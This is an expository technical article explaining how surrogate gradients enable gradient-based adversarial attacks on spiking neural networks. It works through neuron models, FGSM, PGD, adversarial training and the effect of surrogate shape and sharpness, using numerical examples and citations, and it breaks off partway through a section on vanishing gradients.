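# Surrogate-Gradient Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks: How the Choice of Pseudo-Derivative Affects the Adversarial Examples Found

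## Spiking neurons and gradient-based attacks

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose units exchange binary spikes over several time steps, whereas the units of a conventional network exchange real numbers. SNNs attract interest largely because they use little energy, especially on neuromorphic chips, which process spikes directly in hardware. In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) cite a comparison in which an SNN used 0.66 millijoules per image of a handwritten digit and a conventional deep network used 111. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the SNN used 102 millijoules per image and the conventional network 1,035.

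SNNs, like conventional networks, can misclassify an image after a change so small that a person would hardly notice it. The standard way to find such a change is to differentiate the network's error with respect to the input and follow the gradient. This doesn't work in an SNN because a spike is either 0 or 1, and the step between them has no useful slope. The attacker therefore replaces the missing derivative with an invented function, the surrogate gradient, and the success of the attack depends on which function the attacker picks.

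### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most SNNs consist of leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. Such a neuron keeps a running sum of its weighted input, the membrane potential. At each time step part of the old sum leaks away and new input comes in. If the sum reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the sum returns to a baseline. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, write this as two equations, given here without their bias term:

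$$u[t] = \tau\,u[t-1]\,(1 - s[t-1]) + \sum_i w_i\,x_i[t]$$

$$s[t] = H(u[t] - V_{th})$$

Here $u$ is the membrane potential, $x_i$ the inputs, $w_i$ their weights and $s$ the output spike. The leak factor $\tau$ is the fraction of the old potential that remains after a time step. $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 when the potential is at or above the threshold $V_{th}$ and 0 otherwise. The factor $(1 - s[t-1])$ resets the neuron after a spike by multiplying the old potential by zero.

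For example, a neuron with Lun and colleagues' default values, $\tau = 0.5$ and $V_{th} = 1$, might receive three pixels of brightness 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 through the weights 1, 0.5 and −1. Its weighted input is then 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 at every step.

| Time step | Left over from the previous step | Weighted input | Membrane potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
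| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 (reset) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Researchers use several versions of this neuron, which can behave quite differently. Xu and colleagues subtract the threshold after a spike and keep the remainder, which would leave the neuron above at 0.525 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.125 in the fourth step. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a general reset value instead of zero. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), Wang, Zhao and colleagues scale the incoming current by one minus the leak factor, so the potential in the example would rise towards 0.6 and never reach the threshold of 1. They also test an integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no leak, and the parallel spiking neuron, which has no reset and learns a separate threshold for each time step.

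A photograph has no time axis, so an encoder must turn it into a sequence. Direct encoding presents the same real-valued image at every time step, as in the example. Poisson encoding compares each pixel with a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step and sends a spike if the pixel is larger, so a pixel of brightness 0.4 spikes in about 40% of the steps. The random numbers make the gradient vary between draws, so attackers average it over several draws; Wang and colleagues use ten per attack step. Event cameras produce a stream of events instead of photographs, and each event has a time, a position and a polarity (brighter or darker). Software counts the events in successive time windows to make frames, and it caps every count at 1 for chips that accept only spikes.

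### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed a little, so that a person still classifies it correctly and the network does not. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ the original image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the altered image $x'$ that solves

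$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The constraint limits the change in each pixel to at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. A common choice is 8/255, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. (For binary event frames, where a pixel can only flip, attackers limit the number of flipped pixels instead.) The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. It is also white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights and can calculate with them. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

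The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, discards everything but the signs, and moves each pixel by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\right).$$

Suppose that more spikes would raise the loss in the three-pixel example. The attacker should then brighten the two pixels with positive weights and darken the one with the negative weight. With a budget of 8/255, this raises the weighted input from 0.6 to about 0.678. The potential is then 0.678, 1.018, 0.678, 1.018, so the neuron spikes in steps 2 and 4. This hard-to-see change doubles the neuron's output, but only because all three signs are right. If the attacker had misjudged the sign of the first pixel, which has the largest positive weight, the input would have reached only about 0.616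 and the neuron would have produced the same single spike as before.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step with a smaller step size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left[x^k + \eta \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^k), y)\right)\right].$$

The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. A typical attack takes five steps of 4/255 within a budget of 8/255. Without the projection, these steps could add up to 20/255. Many attackers start PGD from a random point inside the budget.

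PGD requires the attacker to guess a good step size, whereas Auto-PGD adjusts it automatically. Auto-PGD starts with large, exploratory steps and monitors the loss, reducing the step size when the loss stops growing fast enough. Each update also includes a share of the previous one, called momentum, which keeps the search from reversing direction at every small fluctuation.

### Adversarial training

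The most common defence uses the attack itself as training material. Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on the worst permitted version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights to produce altered images, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies them correctly. A network trained this way loses some accuracy on unaltered images. In Lun and colleagues' experiments, a spiking ResNet-18 classified 94.72% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after standard training and 90.65% after adversarial training with a small budget of 2/255.

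Nobody solves the inner maximization problem exactly. SNN researchers usually run 5 to 10 steps of PGD, computing the gradients with the same surrogate they use to train the network's weights. Wang and colleagues argue that the result falls far short of the true maximum. If they are right, a network trained this way has learned to resist the adversarial examples that one surrogate finds, and it is unclear whether it can resist others.

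Several variants of adversarial training recur in the experiments. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image for the largest difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images, with a weighting factor to balance accuracy against robustness. Regularised adversarial training (RAT) also constrains the weights to limit how much each layer can amplify a disturbance, and sparsity regularisation (SR) penalises input gradients that spread over many pixels. Xu and colleagues test four further schemes. Friendly adversarial training stops PGD early once an image fools the network. Their diffusion-model scheme supplies TRADES with large numbers of generated images. HIRE-SNN changes the input noise between segments of the time sequence. Temporal information concentration controls how much information the network carries at each time step. Xu and colleagues classify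 it as adversarial training too, although the loss they give for it contains no inner maximisation.

### Reading the success rates

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the network misclassifies, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly. The two add up to 100% when computed on the same set of inputs, but researchers do not all use the same set.

If a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify half of those 800, the attack's success rate is 50% over the correctly classified images. The rate over all images is 60%, because the 200 original mistakes also count as successes. Robust accuracy is 50% over the correctly classified images and 40% over all images. In general, if $c$ is the accuracy on clean images and $a$ is the success rate among correctly classified ones, the success rate over all images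 is $1 - c(1-a)$.

Xu and colleagues state that they attack 1,000 correctly classified images from each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 from ImageNet. They report robust accuracy on these same images, so it is higher than it would be on a full test set. Lun and colleagues specify correctly classified inputs only for their attacks on binary event frames, so the denominator for their other attacks has to be inferred. On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 test samples, their network has an accuracy of 78.8%, and every success rate they print for it corresponds to a whole number of samples out of 788. This suggests that they excluded samples the network misclassified before the attack.

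Wang and colleagues give no denominator either, but their success rates on CIFAR10-DVS are all multiples of 0.1%, which suggests that they count all 1,000 samples, including those the network misclassifies without an attack. If so, the success rate on their adversarially trained network, which has a clean accuracy of 79.7%, starts at 20.3%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, the corresponding network has a clean accuracy of 51.9%, so the same way of counting would start at 48.1%. The choice of denominator doesn't affect the ranking of attacks on a single network, since a better attack scores higher either way, but it makes success rates from different papers hard to compare.

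### Why the plain chain rule returns zero

All of these attacks need $\nabla_x L$. In a conventional network the chain rule supplies it, by multiplying the derivatives of all the operations between a pixel and the loss. For the example neuron the same rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s[t]} \cdot H'(u[t] - V_{th}) \cdot \frac{\partial u[t]}{\partial x_i}.$$

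The last factor is not a problem, because brighter pixels change the membrane potential smoothly and by a known amount as long as the spike pattern stays the same. The problem is $H'$, the derivative of the step function, which is a Dirac delta and so is zero everywhere except at the threshold. The potentials in the table lie 0.4 below the threshold, 0.1 below, 0.05 above and 0.4 below, so $H'$ is zero for all four and the sum is zero. In a deeper network, every path from a pixel to the loss crosses at least one such step function, usually one per layer, and a single zero factor makes that path's contribution to the gradient zero.

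The zero derivative is correct. The example neuron produces exactly the same spikes for any constant weighted input between about 0.572 and 0.666, so the loss is flat within that range. The derivative only measures the effect of infinitely small changes, but the attacker can make a finite change of 0.078, which is enough to leave the range.

These attacks fail when the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD stays at its starting point, so with a random start it only adds random noise to the image. An evaluator could mistake the resulting low success rate for robustness, a problem known as gradient masking.

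Training has the same problem because updating the weights also requires gradients. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026), which does not study attacks, cites the zero derivative as its reason for using a surrogate. Attackers adopted surrogate gradients from work on training.

### What the attacker knows

For a conventional network, the weights and architecture are enough to compute the gradient, because each operation determines its own derivative. For an SNN, the gradient also depends on the choice of surrogate. In their threat model, Lun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, the architecture and the forward function of the neurons, including the leak, threshold and reset, but not the surrogate used in training. Their scenario is someone who gets hold of a neuromorphic device. The device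 only runs the network forwards, so its makers have no reason to store the surrogate on it. The attacker can't infer the surrogate from the device's behaviour either, because two networks with identical weights and neurons produce identical spikes whatever surrogate each was trained with.

This threat model is sensible for a stolen device, but not every experiment follows it. The usual baseline is an attack with the training surrogate, which assumes the attacker knows more than Lun and colleagues allow. They doubt that this extra knowledge helps much. A surrogate that works well for training the weights need not give good gradients for the input. Hiding the surrogate is also a poor defence, because the functions in common use are few and public, so an attacker can try each one. Xu and colleagues try seven. They change the surrogate only in the backward pass, so the network and its predictions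 on any given image stay the same and only the attacker's gradient changes.

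## How a surrogate gradient carries the loss back to the input

A surrogate-gradient attack keeps every factor in the chain rule except $H'$, the derivative of the step function, and puts a function $g$ with useful values in its place. If $v[t] = u[t] - V_{th}$ is the distance of a neuron's membrane potential from its threshold, the substitution is

$$H'(v[t]) \;\rightarrow\; g(v[t]).$$

The attacker makes this substitution at every neuron and every time step of the backward pass.

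### One attack step

The attacker begins the step with a forward pass on the current image, storing every membrane potential and every spike. The neurons fire as they would in normal use, so the computed loss is the network's true loss on that image.

The backward pass runs through the layers from last to first and, within each layer, through the time steps from last to first. This is backpropagation through time, which SNN researchers often call spatio-temporal backpropagation (STBP). It treats the network as one long chain of operations that contains a separate copy of each neuron for each time step. For each copy the attacker computes $d[t]$, the effect on the loss of a small rise in the membrane potential. Let $e[t]$ be the effect that a spike at time $t$ has on the loss through the next layer. For the LIF neuron with a reset to zero, the chain rule then gives

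$$d[t] = \underbrace{g(v[t])\,e[t]}_{\text{spatial}} + \underbrace{\tau\,(1-s[t])\,d[t+1]}_{\text{temporal}} - \underbrace{g(v[t])\,\tau\,u[t]\,d[t+1]}_{\text{reset}} .$$

The spatial path leads through the neuron's spike to the next layer. The temporal path leads through the potential that remains after the leak, so a spike closes it because the reset leaves no potential. The reset path exists because a spike removes the $\tau u[t]$ that the neuron would otherwise have carried into the next step, so its sign is negative. The surrogate appears in the spatial and reset paths but not in the temporal one. Xu and colleagues use a neuron that subtracts the threshold instead of resetting to zero, so its temporal path stays open after a spike and its reset path contains $V_{th}$ in place of $\tau u[t]$.

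To move down a layer, the attacker multiplies the values $d[t]$ by the connecting weights and adds them up, which gives $e[t]$ for the neurons below. At the bottom, the gradient for pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \sum_t \sum_j w_{ji}\,d_j[t],$$

where $j$ runs over the neurons of the first layer. The sum over time is there because direct encoding presents the same pixel at every step.

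The three-pixel neuron from the previous section had potentials of 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 0.6, and fired in the third step. Suppose each spike raises the loss by 1, so $e[t] = 1$, and the attacker uses the triangular surrogate $g(v) = \max(0, 1 - |v|)$.

| Time step | Distance from threshold | Surrogate | $d[t]$ without the reset path | $d[t]$ with the reset path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
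| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 1.38 | 0.96 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| Sum | | | 4.21 | 3.12 |

Multiplying the sum by the weights 1, 0.5 and −1 gives pixel gradients of 4.21, 2.11 and −4.21 without the reset path, and 3.12, 1.56 and −3.12 with it, whereas the plain chain rule gave zero for all three. With either set of surrogate gradients, FGSM brightens the first two pixels and darkens the third, which is the change that doubled the neuron's output.

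*Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) reports that most SNN simulators leave the reset path out of the backward pass because this improves training when the surrogate is poorly scaled.

### The functions in common use

Researchers write the same surrogates with different constants, which makes them hard to compare. The formulas below use one convention, in which the sharpness $\alpha$ is the height of the surrogate at the threshold and the area under the curve is 1. A higher $\alpha$ therefore makes the curve taller and narrower. The straight-through estimator is the exception, since it has no width. The last three columns give values for $\alpha = 1$ at distances of 0, 0.5 and 1 from the threshold.

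| Surrogate | $g(v)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular | $\alpha$ if $\lvert v\rvert < 1/(2\alpha)$, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 (edge) | 0 |
| Triangular | $\alpha \max(0,\, 1-\alpha\lvert v\rvert)$ | 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Arctangent | $\alpha / (1+(\pi\alpha v)^2)$ | 1 | 0.288 | 0.092 |
| Sigmoid | $4\alpha\, e^{-4\alpha v}/(1+e^{-4\alpha v})^2$ | 1 | 0.420 | 0.071 |
| Fast sigmoid | $\alpha / (1+2\alpha\lvert v\rvert)^2$ | 1 | 0.250 | 0.111 |
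| Exponential | $\alpha\, e^{-2\alpha\lvert v\rvert}$ | 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 |
| Gaussian | $\alpha\, e^{-\pi\alpha^2 v^2}$ | 1 | 0.456 | 0.043 |
| Straight-through | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The arctangent, sigmoid and fast sigmoid surrogates are named after the smooth curves whose derivatives they are. The rectangular and triangular surrogates are zero beyond a certain distance from the threshold, so neurons further away than that pass no gradient back through their spikes. The others shrink towards zero without reaching it. The fast sigmoid and arctangent fall steeply near the threshold but have long tails, whereas the Gaussian stays high for longer and then drops almost to zero.

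Published versions use other constants. *Direct training high-performance deep spiking neural networks*, a review of training methods, gives the arctangent a height of $\alpha/2$, so its $\alpha = 2$ is $\alpha = 1$ here. The arctangent that Xu and colleagues use also corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, but they use the plain sigmoid, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1/4$ and has the values 0.25, 0.235 and 0.197. It is therefore nearly the same for a neuron at the threshold as for one far away. Their fast sigmoid, $1/(1+(1+|v|)^2)$, is flatter than the usual function of that name. They print the exponential surrogate with the exponential in the denominator, which is presumably a misprint because it would make the surrogate grow with distance from the threshold.

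The straight-through estimator comes from work on binary networks with random outputs, and it ignores the step. Gygax and Zenke review several analyses of it. According to one, the estimator is guaranteed to give the correct sign of the gradient only in shallow networks. Another, on networks with quantised activations, found that the plain version did not produce useful weight updates, but a version cut off outside a fixed range did. Such a cut-off turns the straight-through estimator into a rectangular surrogate.

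For the single example neuron, any positive surrogate gives the pixel gradients the right signs if the attacker leaves out the reset path, because each gradient is the pixel's weight times the same positive number. The choice of surrogate starts to matter when a pixel affects several neurons in opposite ways. Suppose a pixel feeds one neuron 0.5 below its threshold with a weight of 1, and another exactly at its threshold with a weight of −0.6. If a spike from either would raise the loss equally, the gradient is proportional to $g(0.5) - 0.6\,g(0)$. This is −0.1 for the triangular surrogate and −0.18 for the sigmoid with $\alpha = 1$, so an attacker using either would darken the pixel, whereas it is +0.085 for the sigmoid with $\alpha = 1/4$ and +0.4 for the straight-through estimator, so an attacker using either of those would brighten it.

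### What the surrogate estimates

The functions in the table look arbitrary, but for a single neuron they have a precise meaning. Mukhoty, Bojković and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Training of SNN using Local Zeroth Order Method*, derive them from finite differences. A zeroth-order method estimates a slope from the values of a function alone, by nudging its argument up and down and comparing the results. Applied to the step function with a nudge of size $\delta z$, where $z$ is a random number with a mean square of 1, the estimate is

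$$G(v; z) = \frac{H(v+\delta z) - H(v-\delta z)}{2\delta}\,z .$$

This is the usual difference quotient, with $2\delta z$ in the denominator, multiplied by a weight of $z^2$ that averages 1. If the nudge is smaller than the distance to the threshold, the neuron spikes at both points or at neither, and $G$ is zero. If the nudge is larger, exactly one of the two points lies above the threshold and $G = |z|/(2\delta)$.

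With nudges of fixed size, $z = \pm 1$, the result is a rectangular surrogate: $1/(2\delta)$ within a distance $\delta$ of the threshold and zero outside. If $z$ instead follows a standard normal distribution with density $\varphi$, the average over all nudges is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \int_{|z| > |v|/\delta} \frac{|z|}{2\delta}\,\varphi(z)\,dz = \frac{1}{\delta}\int_{|v|/\delta}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,dz .$$

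Since the derivative of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\,\varphi(z)$, the last integral equals $\varphi(v/\delta)$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{1}{\delta\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\delta^2}\right).$$

This is the Gaussian surrogate of width $\delta$, without any approximation. In the notation of the table, $\alpha = 1/(\delta\sqrt{2\pi})$.

The same function can be derived by adding Gaussian noise of width $\delta$ to the membrane potential. The neuron's firing probability then rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the potential passes the threshold, and the slope of this probability is the same Gaussian. The surrogate is therefore wrong for the real neuron, whose slope is zero, but exact for a noisy version of it. The noisy version is often more useful to an attacker, because the attack will shift the potential by a finite amount and the attacker needs to know whether that shift is likely to cross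 the threshold.

Mukhoty and colleagues extend the result to other noise distributions, such as uniform and Laplace, which give other surrogates. They also show the converse. For a symmetric surrogate that declines away from the threshold and has a finite area, such as the sigmoid surrogate, they construct a distribution of nudges that reproduces it on average, provided that a certain integral converges. Their training method uses a handful of random nudges instead of the average, so most neurons get a gradient of exactly zero and the computer can skip them. In one experiment, fewer than 0.6% of the neurons were active in the backward pass. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* constructs a surrogate for attacks from the same finite-difference formula.

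An attacker could in principle do without a surrogate by applying finite differences to the whole network, but the amount of computation is an obstacle. Mukhoty and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of variables, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The step functions also amplify the variance of these estimates, according to *Zeroth-Order Forward-Only SNN Training Inspiring Neuromorphic On-Chip Learning*, which studies gradients for weights rather than inputs. Perturbing each neuron separately avoids the need for so many samples, but the attacker then has to combine the estimates with the chain rule.

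### From one neuron to many layers

The chain rule multiplies slopes, which describe small changes, but a spike is a large change. Suppose a hidden neuron connects with a weight of 1 to an output neuron with a threshold of 0.9, and both neurons have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The output neuron fires with a probability of about 0.631 if it receives a spike and 0.001 if it doesn't. If $p$ is the firing probability of the hidden neuron, the expected output is $0.631\,p + 0.001\,(1-p)$, so a small rise in $p$ raises the expected output by 0.63 times as much.

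The surrogate computation uses the slope of the output neuron at its actual potential. If the hidden neuron fires, the output neuron is 0.1 above its threshold and the surrogate gives 1.26, twice the true factor. If the hidden neuron stays silent, the output neuron is 0.9 below its threshold and the surrogate gives 0.015. Both values are wrong even though both surrogates match the noise exactly. In a noisy network where the hidden neuron fires half the time, the values average 0.64, so the errors nearly cancel. A deterministic network always produces the same spikes for the same image, so the attacker gets only one of the two values and its error remains.

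Gygax and Zenke analyse this situation in general, using stochastic networks in which each neuron fires with a probability that depends on its membrane potential. The derivative of the expected output doesn't split into one factor per layer, because the expectation of a product equals the product of the expectations only if the factors are independent, and each layer's activity depends on that of the layer before.

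Gygax and Zenke then turn to stochastic automatic differentiation, a method for differentiating programs that contain random discrete choices. One variant runs the network once and keeps the resulting spikes fixed. At each neuron it takes the slope of the expected output given those spikes, and it multiplies the slopes along each path. They show that this is the surrogate-gradient computation, as long as the surrogate equals the slope of the neuron's firing probability. Surrogate gradients therefore have a theoretical basis in noisy networks, and the noise determines which surrogate to use. The estimate is still biased in these networks, but it trains them well. Their stochastic network for recognising spoken digits reached a test accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 84.3% for a deterministic one.

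The theory gives much less guidance for deterministic networks, which are the usual target of attacks. As a neuron's noise shrinks to zero, the matching surrogate becomes infinitely tall and narrow, which makes it useless. Practitioners therefore pick a moderate width, even though the network has no noise to justify it.

Comparing the surrogate gradient with the true gradient of a spiking network would not be informative either, since the true gradient is zero. Gygax and Zenke therefore test small networks in which steep sigmoids replace the steps. These have a proper gradient, and a flatter sigmoid plays the part of the surrogate. In one of these networks a first unit feeds two others, which act on the output with opposite signs. The two paths contribute as follows, apart from a positive factor that they share:

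- With the true slopes (steepness 100), the sum is 0.05 × 0.0701 − 0.1 × 0.0066 ≈ +0.0028.
- With the surrogate slopes (steepness 25), it is 0.05 × 0.227 − 0.1 × 0.173 ≈ −0.0060.

The second path has the larger weight, but its unit is nearly saturated and hardly responds to small changes. The flatter surrogate doesn't reflect this saturation, so it gives the second path too much influence and reverses the sign of the total gradient. Gygax and Zenke computed this gradient for the weight between the input and the first unit. The gradient for the input contains the same two paths, so if that weight is small and positive, the surrogate also gives the input gradient the wrong sign.

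Surrogate gradients are not, in general, the gradients of any loss, even one smoother than the real loss, so following them need not lead to an optimum of such a loss. Gygax and Zenke showed this with a test from calculus. If a set of slopes belongs to a function, adding them up along a closed path must give zero, just as a hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height. Around a circle in weight space, the true slopes added up to zero but the surrogate slopes did not, and finer steps did not remove the difference.

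They ran this test on weights, but a small example shows that it can fail for pixels too. Two pixels each feed their own hidden neuron with a weight of 2 and a threshold of 1, so each neuron fires when its pixel is at least half bright. An output neuron with a threshold of 1 receives these spikes with weights of 1 and 0.5. Both pixels start black. The first turns white, then the second does, then the first turns black again, and then the second does. With the triangular surrogate, the predicted changes in the output are +0.5, +0.375, −0.5 and −0.125, which add up to +0.25 even though the final image is the same as the first.

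PGD with a surrogate is therefore not guaranteed to reach a maximum of any function, and it could in principle cycle through the same images. The attack can still succeed, because the attacker only needs a misclassified image and can use the exact forward pass to check after every step whether the true loss has risen.

### When the height of the surrogate matters

The height of the surrogate doesn't affect attacks that use signed steps, such as FGSM and PGD, if every path from a pixel to the loss crosses the same number of surrogates, $K$. Multiplying $g$ by a positive constant $c$ then multiplies each path's contribution, and therefore the whole gradient, by $c^K$. These attacks discard the size of the gradient and all signs stay the same, so they produce exactly the same image. The condition holds in a plain stack of layers without the reset path. The temporal path contains no surrogate,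 so it doesn't change $K$.

In a residual network, skip connections let some paths bypass a block of layers and cross fewer surrogates than others, so rescaling the surrogate can change the sign of a pixel's gradient. Suppose that paths with two surrogates contribute +3 to the gradient and paths with four contribute −4, for a total of −1. Halving the surrogate changes the contributions to +0.75 and −0.25, so the total becomes +0.5 and the attack moves the pixel in the opposite direction. Lowering the surrogate increases the relative influence of paths that cross fewer surrogates, and raising it does the reverse.

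The reset path has a similar effect, because the gradient is multiplied by another surrogate each time it passes through a reset. For the example neuron, multiplying the triangular surrogate by 10 raises the sum without the reset path from 4.21 to 42.1. With the reset path, the sum changes from 3.12 to −32.9, and the attacker moves all three pixels in the wrong direction. Xu and colleagues include the reset path in their formulas, so if their code follows those formulas, the surrogate's height can affect their results even on networks without skip connections.

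Gygax and Zenke observed the same interaction in training. Including the reset path made no difference when they scaled the surrogate to a height of 1, but it reduced accuracy when they did not. They also note that the unscaled factor accumulates across layers, although an optimiser that sets a separate learning rate for each weight may partly compensate.

### Why training tolerates a choice that attacks may not

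Zenke and Vogels (2021), in *The Remarkable Robustness of Surrogate Gradient Learning for Instilling Complex Function in Spiking Neural Networks*, studied the choice of surrogate for training. A 2020 Zenke Lab post under nearly the same title describes systematically varying the surrogate's shape. Gygax and Zenke cite the work as evidence that training is robust to the choice, although extremely sharp surrogates made training unstable and gave poor results. Attacks are far more sensitive to the choice of surrogate. On one CIFAR-10 network, Xu and colleagues measured success rates from 17.4% to 94.6%, depending on the attack surrogate.

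The most obvious explanation is that during training the weights adapt to the surrogate, and thousands of updates on different images may average out its errors. An attacker works with fixed weights and a single image, usually for a few dozen steps at most. Depth may also explain the difference. The gradient for a pixel has to cross every spiking layer, so it accumulates errors from all of them. The gradient for a weight near the output crosses few surrogates or none, and a network may learn well enough if its later layers get good gradients. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

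Some evidence supports Lun and colleagues' view that a surrogate used for training need not suit computing gradients with respect to the input. When Xu and colleagues attacked networks trained with HIRE-SNN, the method's own surrogate worked best on CIFAR-10, but five others beat it on CIFAR-100. These results don't explain why the training surrogate is not always the best one for an attack.

The signed step may add to the problem because it moves a pixel with a tiny, unreliable gradient as far as one with a large gradient, so small errors can have large effects. Nobody has tested this explanation in isolation either, and the contrast with training is only partial, because many optimisers also even out the sizes of the updates.

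Part of the sensitivity may come from the surrogate's width rather than its shape. Xu and colleagues compare an arctangent with $\alpha = 1$ to a sigmoid with $\alpha = 1/4$, which changes both width and shape, so their experiment cannot separate the two effects.

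## Sharpness: vanishing gradients against misleading ones

A narrow surrogate is close to zero for most neurons, so little of the loss signal gets back to the input. A wide one gives weight to neurons that the attack cannot push across their thresholds, so the computed gradient may point the wrong way. In *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, Lun and colleagues call the first problem gradient vanishing and the second gradient mismatch, meaning that the gradient fails to reflect how the loss really changes. Raising the sharpness $\alpha$ to reduce the mismatch risks losing the signal.

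### Two neurons, one of them out of reach

Suppose an input has the value 0.5 and the attacker may move it up or down by at most 0.2. It feeds two neurons, each with a weight of 1. Neuron A has a threshold of 0.6 and adds 1 to the loss if it fires. Neuron B has a threshold of 1.3 and subtracts 3 from the loss if it fires. The highest value the attacker can reach is 0.7, which makes A fire and leaves B silent, so the attacker should raise the input to increase the loss.

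A rectangular surrogate with half-width $w$ has a height of $1/(2w)$. Neuron A is 0.1 below its threshold and B is 0.8 below.

| Half-width $w$ | Height | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | up |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | down |

The narrowest surrogate excludes both neurons. The widest includes B, which outweighs A, so the attacker moves down to 0.3 and the loss stays the same. Any half-width between 0.1 and 0.8 gives the gradient the right sign.

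As the derivation from finite differences showed, a rectangular surrogate gives the effect of nudging the potential up and down by exactly $w$. With $w = 1$, this means moving the input from −0.5 to 1.5, which would make both neurons fire and change the loss by −2, or −1 per unit. This slope is wrong for the attack because the attacker can't move the input that far. A surrogate with $w = 0.2$, equal to the budget, gives +2.5, which is exactly the finite difference the attacker needs.

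Setting the width equal to the budget works here because there is one input, one layer and a weight of 1. In a real network, the best width varies across the network. A first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of many pixels, so its input can shift by up to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute weights, which differs from neuron to neuron. In later layers, the shift depends on which spikes appear or disappear in the previous layer.

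The arctangent surrogate, $\alpha/(1+(\pi\alpha v)^2)$, shows the same reversal of sign:

| Sharpness $\alpha$ | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Gradient | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.91 | −0.41 | +0.50 | up |
| 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.54 | −0.29 | down |

The gradient's sign changes at a sharpness of about 0.58. At high sharpness, the arctangent differs from the rectangle because it never reaches zero. Even at $\alpha = 100$, the gradient is +0.10 and FGSM still steps in the right direction.

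Gradients vanish in a subtler way when the surrogate has such long tails. For neurons where $\alpha$ is much larger than $1/(\pi|v|)$, the arctangent surrogate is close to $1/(\pi^2\alpha v^2)$. Raising $\alpha$ further shrinks all their gradients by the same factor, which does not change a signed step. But the factor $1/v^2$ still gives a neuron 0.01 from its threshold 10,000 times the weight of a neuron 1 away. The chain rule multiplies these factors from layer to layer, so a few neurons very close to their thresholds can determine most of the gradient.

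### Measuring how much of the gradient vanishes

Wang and colleagues give a formal account of vanishing in their paper for the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR. They consider surrogates that are symmetric about the threshold, never increase with distance from it and have an area of 1. All the functions tabulated in the previous section qualify except the straight-through estimator. For a neuron at a distance $x$ from its threshold, they define the vanishing degree as the area of the surrogate between $-x$ and $x$:

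$$G(x) = \int_{-x}^{x} g(t)\,dt .$$

$G$ is 0 for a neuron at its threshold and rises towards 1 with distance. A neuron with $G$ near 1 is far out in the surrogate's tail, with almost all of the surrogate's area closer to the threshold. The exact derivative of the step function has all its area at the threshold, so $G$ is 1 for every neuron that isn't exactly there.

Because the surrogate is symmetric, $G$ is twice the area from 0 to $x$. For the arctangent this gives

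$$G(x) = 2\int_0^x \frac{\alpha}{1+(\pi\alpha t)^2}\,dt = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\pi\alpha x).$$

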